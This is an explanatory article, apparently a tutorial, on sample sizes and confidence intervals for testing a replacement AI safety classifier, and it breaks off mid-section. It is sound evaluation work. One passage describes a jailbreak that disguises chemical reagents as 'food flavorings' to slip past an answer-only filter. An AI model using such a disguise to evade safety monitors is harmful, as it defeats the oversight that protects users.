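# Sample sizes and confidence intervals for replacing a safety classifier

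## What changes when a safety classifier is replaced

A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, an answer or an upload for harm and flags it when the score passes a set level. Companies that run chatbots and comment sections use these classifiers because people cannot read all the traffic. Operators replace them fairly often. A newer model may be cheaper or may be expected to detect harm better, or the supplier may withdraw the old one. The operator then has to decide whether the proposed classifier (the candidate) can replace the one in use (the incumbent), usually based on a test that contains few harmful examples.

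Sometimes a supplier forces the replacement by withdrawing its classifier. In April 2025 OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would withdraw its text-moderation models. Its *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown on 27 October 2025, with omni-moderation as the recommended replacement. A larger forced replacement is due on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Google subsidiary will then switch off Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, and will not provide direct migration support. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Any site that still relies on it needs a successor, whose verdicts may differ.

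### Where the classifier sits

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before a classifier can detect it. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's safety classifier for chatbot conversations, lists as prerequisites a taxonomy of risks and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each risk.

The operator can check requests, answers or both. A filter on requests acts before the chat model writes anything, but it also blocks requests that the model would have handled safely. A filter on answers avoids this problem, but it delays the reply and cannot undo an action the model has already taken through a software tool. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these placements on 1,250 conversations with human labels. Filtering answers alone left the largest share of users with a safe and relevant reply, while filtering both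 requests and answers let fewer harmful answers through.

An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the request that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design at Anthropic after finding attacks that a separate answer filter could not detect. In one attack, the user tells the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the answer looks harmless without that instruction. Their later systems chain two classifiers. In one version, a model that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate model, and only the second model can trigger a refusal. An operator who replaces a request filter with an exchange classifier, or replaces one classifier in such a chain, therefore changes the classifier's input as well as its accuracy.

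### From a score to a flag

Most safety classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which content is flagged. Many are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. A lower threshold catches more borderline harm and a higher one discards more doubtful detections, as *OpenGuardrails* (2025) explains for its own adjustable setting.

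OpenAI's moderation service is a typical example. It returns separate results for the user's input and the model's output, each with a yes-or-no flag and scores in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block content automatically. An operator may send flagged material to a human reviewer or act against an account that keeps submitting it. Hu and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the flagged answer and then running the new version through the filter.

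Operators usually choose a threshold to reach a target rate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Nearly all of those conversations are harmless, so this fixes the false alarm rate in advance, and the resulting threshold determines the share of harm the classifier catches.

### One day of traffic

Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, each made up of a request and its answer, and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The incumbent flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.5% of the harmless ones. An ordinary day then looks like this:

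| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All exchanges | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that it does not flag, here the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 4,995 of 999,000 a day, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 900 of 5,895, or about 15%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.1%.

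A precision of 15% is normal when harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than precision, because the incumbent classifies 99.5% of exchanges correctly, while a classifier that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right.

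The assumed prevalence of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) is within the range that operators report. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a rate of 0.88% for harassment in production traffic. Such estimates depend on the definition and detection method, and OpenAI warns that its own may change materially.

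The table assumes that somebody knows which exchanges are harmful. In practice the operator labels a sample, and a random sample of 10,000 exchanges from this service would contain about ten harmful ones. Recall measured on so few is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise. The interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If the incumbent flags 90 of 100 harmful test exchanges, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. (This is the Wilson interval, which Hu and colleagues also use for their main rates.) On this service's traffic, that range corresponds to between 55 and 174 missed harmful exchanges a day.

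*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of how to monitor safety classifiers as conditions change, requires a recall of at least 76.05%. It reports one recall estimate of 76.4%, with an interval from 72.8% to 79.7%, and another of 72.3%, with an interval from 58.2% to 83.1%. The first estimate meets the requirement and the second does not, but both intervals include values above and below 76.05%. Their widths correspond to samples of roughly 580 and 47 harmful examples, respectively.

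Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose the candidate's true recall is 85%, five points below the incumbent's, and the operator tests each classifier on a separate sample of 200 harmful exchanges. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would detect the drop about one time in three, a power of about 33%. Otherwise, the operator would find no significant difference, and the service would let through 50 more harmful exchanges every day.

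### What else changes with the model

The candidate may also differ from the incumbent in ways that a single recall figure doesn't show, beginning with the threshold. A score of 0.7 can mean different things on the two models, so a threshold that suited the incumbent may not suit the candidate. When OpenAI introduced omni-moderation, it recalibrated the scores to match the probability of a violation more closely, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI's current documentation says that it will keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration, so an operator's classifier can be replaced without the operator choosing to replace it.

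The usual threshold of 0.5 is not a safe default either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that two of them had their highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at thresholds near 0.1. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one classifier's recall on 105 harmful requests that a chat model had answered varied widely with the threshold. Recall was 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 24% at 1%, 45% at 2% and 62% at 5%. For the service in the example, raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 5% would increase false alarms from about 5,000 a day to about 50,000.

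Some candidate classifiers give the operator almost no room to adjust the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict were at zero or one. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

The definition of harm can change too. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers, and those with a fixed list of harms had from 4 to 23 categories. The top performer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, can return "controversial" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". Counting controversial cases as unsafe gave it a recall of 83.97% on 79,331 examples and ranked it first. Counting them as safe on the same examples cut recall to 46.75%, which would have ranked it tenth, and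 raised precision from 68.79% to 89.12%.

Neither way of counting Qwen3Guard's controversial cases, as safe or as unsafe, is correct in general. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 on the ToxicChat benchmark when these cases count as unsafe and 82.8 when they count as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, it scores 91.4 when they count as unsafe and 76.0 when they count as safe. The Qwen team attributes such conflicts to datasets and classifiers that follow different safety policies. An operator would therefore have to decide how its own policy treats controversial cases before comparing Qwen3Guard with another classifier.

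Language coverage varies at least as much. The Qwen team lists 119 languages and dialects for its classifier. Perspective handles 18, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most used open alternative, handles seven. A site that switched from Perspective to Detoxify after testing only in English would not know how Detoxify performs in the languages it doesn't support. An English test can also miss improvements. OpenAI reported that omni-moderation improved on its predecessor in 98% of 40 languages, with a more than sixfold improvement in Telugu.

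Two classifiers with similar overall recall can also miss different kinds of harmful content. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, DuoGuard had an overall recall of 63.6% and DynaGuard 66.6%. DuoGuard caught 77% of profanity and 24% of threats, while DynaGuard caught 48% and 57%. The operator of a children's comment section could reasonably prefer DuoGuard, and a service worried about violence could prefer DynaGuard, but neither could tell this from the three-point gap in overall recall. These figures need some caution because about 73% of the harmful examples were labeled using Perspective scores above 0.5, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with Perspective.

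A newer version of a classifier can perform worse than the older one. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on all seven English benchmarks for requests, with an average F1 of 75.9 against 79.4.

### Three questions for the decision

The decision to replace a safety classifier depends on whether the candidate misses more harmful content than the current one, whether it disrupts more harmless users, and whether the test data resembles real traffic.

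Misses and false alarms need to be assessed separately because they affect different people. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that check reasoning models, links a high false-positive rate to blocked safe content and a worse user experience, and a high miss rate to users' exposure to unsafe content. Harmless exchanges also far outnumber harmful ones in the running example, so one percentage point of recall corresponds to 10 harmful exchanges a day, while a tenth of a point on the false-positive rate corresponds to about 1,000 harmless ones. A candidate with 92% recall and a 0.8% false-positive rate would catch 20 more harmful exchanges a day than the current classifier and raise about 3,000 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Regime-Conditional Verification* limits both errors by combining its minimum recall with a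 6.92% cap on over-blocking.

More examples narrow the confidence intervals for misses and false alarms, but if the test set doesn't represent live traffic, those intervals will be around the wrong numbers. Most test sets differ from live traffic by design, because their makers need enough harmful cases to count. Hu and colleagues used prompts that annotators wrote by hand, and their set deliberately contains more harm than real use would. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 54.7% of the examples are harmful. At that share, the incumbent's precision would be above 99% instead of 15%. OpenAI deliberately picks difficult conversations for its mental-health evaluations and says the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

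Reweighting can correct part of the difference between a sample and production traffic. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* drew 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations for each category of harm, then weighted the results to match production rates. This corrects the mix of harmful and harmless cases, but it can't make up for a language or type of attack missing from the sample. It also can't determine the right verdict, on which even experts may disagree. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, for example, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

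## Theory: how many examples one error rate needs

A test measures recall only on its harmful examples, so adding harmless ones does not make the estimate more precise. A set of 200 exchanges, half of them harmful, gives a much more precise estimate than a random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the example service, because the random sample contains only about ten harmful ones.

In the usual model, the classifier catches each harmful example independently with probability p, its true recall. If it catches x of n harmful examples, the estimated recall is p̂ = x/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a recall of 90%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 harmful examples, 3 points with 100 and just under 1 point with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

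Every other rate has its own n. The false-positive rate uses the number of harmless examples, and precision uses the number of flagged examples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with 2,000 labeled texts, 300 of which contain what the classifier is meant to detect. The interval for recall has to use 300, because using 2,000 would make it much too narrow.

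The number of rare cases also limits the power of statistical tests on rare events. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, simulated a test of whether a feature is related to an outcome, with samples of 200 to 2,000. As the sample grew, power rapidly approached 1 when half of each sample had the outcome, but leveled off well below 1 when the number of cases with the outcome stayed at 100.

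### Three intervals for one rate

The interval in most textbooks is the Wald interval. It takes the estimate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ standing in for the unknown p:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful examples, this gives 90.7% to 99.3%.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it doesn't put the estimate in place of the true value. It contains every p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits:

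[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 95 catches out of 100, the limits are 88.8% and 97.8%. At 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, a classifier with this result could miss between 22 and 112 of them. The center of the interval is 93.3% rather than 95% because the formula shifts the estimate toward 50%, as if the test had included about four more examples and the classifier had caught two of them.

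The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the recall at which 95 or more catches would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the recall at which 95 or fewer would be equally rare. The interval is 88.7% to 98.4%.

| Caught | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
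| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

The Wald interval fails when the classifier is good or the sample is small. With 100 examples, its upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the classifier misses one, two or three. When the classifier misses none, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, whatever the sample size. If true recall is 95%, this happens in about 36% of samples of 20 harmful examples. In Anglin's simulations with the same recall and sample size, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 66% of the time.

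Even with 100 examples, the Wald interval still contains the true rate less often than its nominal level. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of up to 100 questions, with true rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate (its coverage). At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage.

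Coverage can even fall as the sample grows. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%, the same as the incumbent's false-positive rate. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 examples and 79.2% with 592. It drops because the number of false alarms must be a whole number. One false alarm in 591 examples gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, while one in 592 gives a limit just below it. About 15% of samples contain exactly one false alarm, and at 592 examples all of their intervals exclude the true rate.

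Wilson coverage also fluctuates, and it drops when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1, but the errors are smaller. The worst coverage in Anglin's simulations was 89%, with 11 examples and a true rate of 95%, and most results were within 2.5 points of the nominal level. Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below the nominal level, but the intervals are wider than necessary, so *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Wilson as a compromise between a liberal Wald and a conservative Clopper-Pearson.

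The statisticians recommend slightly different intervals, but the choice among them matters little for an operator once Wald is ruled out. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) rejects Wald for general use and notes that others often recommend Wilson. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Brown and colleagues prefer Wilson or a particular Bayesian interval for up to 40 examples and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. Agresti-Coull is also Anglin's default. It adds two catches and two misses to the data and then applies the Wald formula, giving 88.5% to 98.1% for 95 of 100. Wilson is a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson suits a promise such as "recall is at least 90%", where falling short of the stated confidence would be worse than a slightly wide interval.

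None of these formulas applies to F1, which is not a simple proportion. Analysts usually bootstrap it: they redraw the test set many times with replacement, compute F1 each time, and take the middle 95% of the values. With small test sets, these intervals, like Wald intervals, contain the true value less often than they should. In Anglin's simulations with 30 to 100 texts, a tenth of them positive, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary example to each of the four cells (caught, missed, false alarm, correctly passed) before redrawing raised coverage to about 95%.

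### What 50 to 5,000 harmful examples buy

The table gives Wilson intervals for two classifiers, one that catches 90% of the harmful test examples and one that catches 98%. The last column is the number of random exchanges an operator would have to label to find that many harmful ones at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Harmful examples | 90% caught | Width | 98% caught | Width | Random exchanges to label |
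|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17.0 points | 89.5% to 99.6% | 10.1 points | 50,000 |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 11.9 points | 93.0% to 99.4% | 6.5 points | 100,000 |
| 500 | 87.1% to 92.3% | 5.3 points | 96.4% to 98.9% | 2.6 points | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 points | 96.9% to 98.7% | 1.8 points | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 89.1% to 90.8% | 1.7 points | 97.6% to 98.4% | 0.8 points | 5,000,000 |

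With 50 harmful examples, an operator can't tell a recall of 80% from one of 95%. With 1,000 examples, the operator can tell 87% from 90%, but few operators will label a million exchanges to find that many.

To plan a test, an operator can choose a margin of error and then find how many harmful examples it requires. According to Anglin's table for the 95% Agresti-Coull interval, a margin of 5 percentage points on either side requires 145 harmful examples if recall is 90%, and 245 if it is 80%. A margin of 2.5 points requires 562 at 90% recall and 983 at 80%. A cautious plan therefore assumes a lower recall than the supplier advertises.

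A margin in percentage points can make a test seem more precise than it is, though. At a recall of 95%, a margin of five points is as large as the miss rate. The Wilson interval for 95 of 100 puts the miss rate between 2.2% and 11.2%, a fivefold range in the harm that gets through. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. By the normal approximation, estimating an error rate q to within a fifth of its value takes about 96(1 − q)/q examples. That is 864 harmful examples for a miss rate of 10%, about 1,800 for 5% and about 9,500 for 1%. Each of these tests would contain roughly 90 misses, because relative precision depends on how many errors the operator sees. A better classifier therefore needs a larger test. By the same formula, estimating a false-positive rate of 0.5% takes about 19,000 harmless examples.

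### When the test finds no failures

A classifier that catches all 100 of 100 harmful examples may still miss some harm. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent examples is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for estimating the risk of complications they had not yet seen in samples above 30. Zero misses in 100 harmful examples limits the miss rate to 3%, or 30 missed exchanges a day on the example service. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful examples with zero misses.

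The rule gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on this side, so its limit is about 3.7/n, which is why the bottom row of the first table starts near 96.3% rather than 97%. The one-sided limit rises to about 4.7/n with one miss and 6.3/n with two. An operator who wants to show a miss rate below 1% could plan for 300 examples with no misses, or 630 with at most two. The operator has to choose before the test, because adding examples after seeing a miss changes the error rate of the procedure.

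Testing several kinds of harm weakens the claim further, because with many categories, one with a fairly high miss rate can easily pass by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple limit that holds for all M categories at once, ln(M/0.05)/n. For 13 categories, the number in OpenAI's moderation service, it is about 5.6/n. If each category has 300 examples and no misses, the operator can claim a miss rate below 1% for one category chosen in advance, but only below 1.9% for all 13 at once. M has to count every category tested. Counting only those that had no misses makes the limit too low, because they were selected using the results.

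### How far a clean result should move belief

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not compare the rates below that limit. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts or on half as many. A clean result on 520 prompts is likely in both cases, so it hardly distinguishes them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favors one rate over another. The paper is about red-team evaluation, meaning deliberate attempts to make an AI system produce harm, but the mathematics applies to any failure rate, including a classifier's miss rate.

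Kaur compares an elevated rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. Their ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ,

and multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after a clean result. For 520 prompts and p = 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began at even odds would now put the probability of the elevated rate at about 43%. To bring Λ down to a chosen threshold τ, the test needs

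n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

How small τ should be depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a needless delay. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 1/2 are as follows.

| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
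| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the exact form of the rule of three. The numbers in the other rows also grow tenfold for each tenfold fall in the rate.

Solving the formula for the rate gives the lowest rate that N prompts can test, about −ln τ/[N(1 − r)]. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a benchmark could feasibly contain. With that many prompts, the lowest testable rate is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000, if the odds only have to be halved. Below that rate, an error-free result on a benchmark of feasible size cannot certify safety. For a tenfold change in the odds, the lowest testable rate is about 1 in 22,000. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a laboratory that could run a million independent prompts would lower both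 limits tenfold.

A clean result, meaning a test with no failures, can be strong evidence when the elevated rate is above the boundary. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing none strongly favors the lower rate. A single failure also favors the lower rate, but less strongly. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure favors the elevated rate, and this evidence is 1.7 times as strong, on a logarithmic scale, as the evidence a clean result gives for the lower rate. At 1 in 10,000, it is 26 times as strong.

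The boundary matters less for safety classifiers when the operator has harmful examples to test on. The incumbent misses 10% of harmful exchanges, which are 0.1% of traffic, so 1 in 10,000 exchanges is a missed harm. By Kaur's formula, a tenfold change in the odds takes 46,049 random exchanges without a missed harm. On a set of only harmful examples, the miss rate is 1 in 10, and the same change takes 43 examples without a miss. The two figures agree because 46,049 random exchanges contain about 46 harmful ones. The boundary still applies to extreme claims about rare, catastrophic failures, such as the claim that a classifier lets through fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts to get help with a weapon.

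Kaur's bound assumes approximately independent trials that all fail at the same rate. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last answer, they count as one trial. Such a campaign can still provide more evidence than a large benchmark if it usually succeeds against unsafe systems and rarely against safe ones. For example, if the success rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, which would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a laboratory would have to measure both rates on reference systems to use the method. A test that finds no failures also sets no limit on the failure rate for attacks it leaves out.

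### Precision at the prevalence of real traffic

The share of harmful examples in a test set, called its class balance, does not change what recall and the false-positive rate measure, since each is computed within one class. It does change precision. By Bayes' rule, with prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

For the incumbent (R = 90%, F = 0.5%), precision on a test set that is half harmful is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.0025), or 99.4%. At the live prevalence of 0.1%, it is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.004995), which matches the 15% already found from the day's counts. Precision is 95% at a prevalence of 10% and 65% at 1%. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by R/F, which is 180 here. That makes harm nearly certain if the odds were even before the flag, but still less likely than not if they were 1 to 999.

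An operator who estimates R and F from a sample may know precision less well than either figure suggests. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful test examples and flags five of 1,000 harmless ones. The Wilson interval for recall is 82.6% to 94.5%. With F held at 0.5%, moving recall across that range raises precision only from 14.2% to 15.9%. The interval for the false-positive rate is 0.21% to 1.17%, and moving F across it lowers precision from 29.7% to 7.2%.

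The two uncertainties can be combined on the logarithmic scale. The standard error of ln(R/F) is approximately

√(1/catches − 1/harmful examples + 1/false alarms − 1/harmless examples).

Here the false alarms contribute 0.2 and everything else almost nothing, so the interval's width depends almost entirely on the five false alarms. The approximation is rough with so few false alarms, but it shows where more examples would help.

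| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | False alarms | 95% interval for precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 7% to 30% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 7% to 30% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 12% to 19% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 500 | 14% to 17% |

Using ten times as many harmless examples narrows the interval by about two thirds, while using ten times as many harmful ones leaves it unchanged to the nearest percentage point. Huang and colleagues show that a small subset of the common class gives almost full power when testing whether a feature is related to a rare outcome, but their result does not help estimate a false-positive rate of half a percent.

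The table also treats the prevalence as known, at 0.1%. Precision would be 8% if the prevalence were 0.05%, and 27% if it were 0.2%. Adding test examples would not correct an error in the assumed prevalence.

When a condition is rare, precision can remain very uncertain even after thousands of tests without a false alarm. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a baby who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The previous 13,000 newborns screened had all tested negative. If the test's false-positive rate was zero, the baby certainly had the disorder, but if the rate was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability was 1.7%. Lowering the test's assumed recall from 100% to 90% made little difference.

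They used a Bayesian estimate, which starts from prior knowledge about similar tests. They assumed an average false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which the 13,000 clean results reduced to 1 in 14,000, giving a probability of 5.3%. If they had been more confident in the starting figure, the estimated rate would have been 1 in 2,300 and the probability below 1%, so the answer depended heavily on the prior. The baby turned out to be healthy. Similarly, an operator whose candidate raises no false alarms in a small test needs more harmless traffic before predicting how many flags will be correct.

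### Examples that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent examples, but many safety test sets contain families of related prompts. A red-teamer may write one role-play template and insert 25 harmful requests into it, or one user may supply dozens of messages. A classifier that misses one member of a family will probably miss others, so each further member adds less information than an unrelated example would.

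The intra-class correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In a family of m examples, each outcome has variance σ² and each pair of outcomes has covariance ρσ². The variance of the family's total is then mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent examples. This factor is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect.

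Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful prompts made from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.4 = 294. If the classifier catches 900 of the prompts, the Wilson interval widens from 88.0%–91.7% to 86.0%–92.9%. With k templates, the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 400 here, however many variants the operator adds. A hundred templates with ten variants each would also make 1,000 prompts, but the effective sample size would be 526.

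Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering, using Anthropic's models' results on three tests of ability. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. These tests don't involve safety classifiers, but safety tests are often enlarged in a similar way to MGSM, by translating the same harmful prompts. Several sampled answers to one prompt also form a cluster, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were independent.

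Anglin tested which intervals still work when texts are nested within individuals, using a simulated population of 2,000 people with an average classifier performance of 90% and a ρ of about 0.1. In samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, the unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size corrected most of this shortfall, raising coverage to 93.0% with 20 people. A further correction for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%. That correction multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. For the 40 templates above, it reduces the effective sample size from 294 to about 276.

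The number of people mattered more than the number of texts. With 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, the margin was ±4.3 points if each person contributed ten texts and ±9.3 points if each contributed 50. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, with about 2.6 per person, the ordinary intervals worked without adjustment. A random sample of traffic in which few users appear more than once or twice may therefore need no adjustment. All the main simulations of nested texts used the same correlation and level of performance, so the 65% is specific to those values.

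The clustered standard error that Miller recommends still relies on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that neither it nor the ordinary standard error reached correct coverage in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. Miller's formula is reasonable for a test with hundreds of independent passages, such as DROP, but not for one with a dozen attack templates, where Anglin's corrected intervals or a Bayesian model are safer.

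Clustering causes the most trouble when the test finds no failures. It makes a clean result more likely at any given average failure rate, and Kaur notes that this raises the boundary below which benchmarks cannot certify safety. The operator also can't estimate ρ from a test in which every outcome is the same. If the classifier caught all 1,000 variants of the 40 templates and the prompts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 294 instead gives a rough limit of 1%. If the variants of each template always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 40 independent examples and the limit is about 7%.

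## Theory: how large a test must be to compare two classifiers

To judge whether the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the operator needs an estimate of the difference in recall, with its own confidence interval, as well as a recall estimate for each classifier. Suppose both classifiers judge the same 500 harmful examples, and the incumbent catches 450 (90%) and the candidate 430 (86%). The Wilson intervals are 87.1% to 92.3% for the incumbent and 82.7% to 88.8% for the candidate. These intervals overlap, but a better analysis of the same results gives strong evidence that the candidate is worse. An operator who relied on the overlap might wrongly conclude that the two perform about equally well.

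### Overlapping intervals and insignificant differences

Two 95% confidence intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, 1.96 for each interval. A significance test at the 5% level needs a gap of only 2.77 standard errors, because the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √2 times that of each estimate. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level, so it misses many real losses.

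A significance test that treats the two results as independent samples does only a little better. The 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.05 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large between equally good classifiers, is 0.051. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the operator could still report "no significant difference".

That report would not show that the candidate is as good as the incumbent. Small tests seldom produce significant differences, so an operator who accepts every candidate that shows no significant loss will accept more bad ones as the test gets smaller. With 200 harmful examples per classifier, as in the earlier example, a five-point loss would go undetected two times out of three.

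Developers often make the same mistake when they compress language models, storing them at lower numerical precision to make them cheaper to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None included a limit, stated in advance, on how large a loss would still count as equivalent. Singh also reanalyzed 309 test results that one vendor had published for its compressed models. In 78%, the test was too small to detect a difference or to show that any difference was below two percentage points. These tests measure ability rather than safety classification, but the decision has the same form, since a cheaper model is to replace one already in use.

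### Judging the same examples

The calculation above ignored the fact that both classifiers judged the same 500 examples. A cross-tabulation of their verdicts uses that information:

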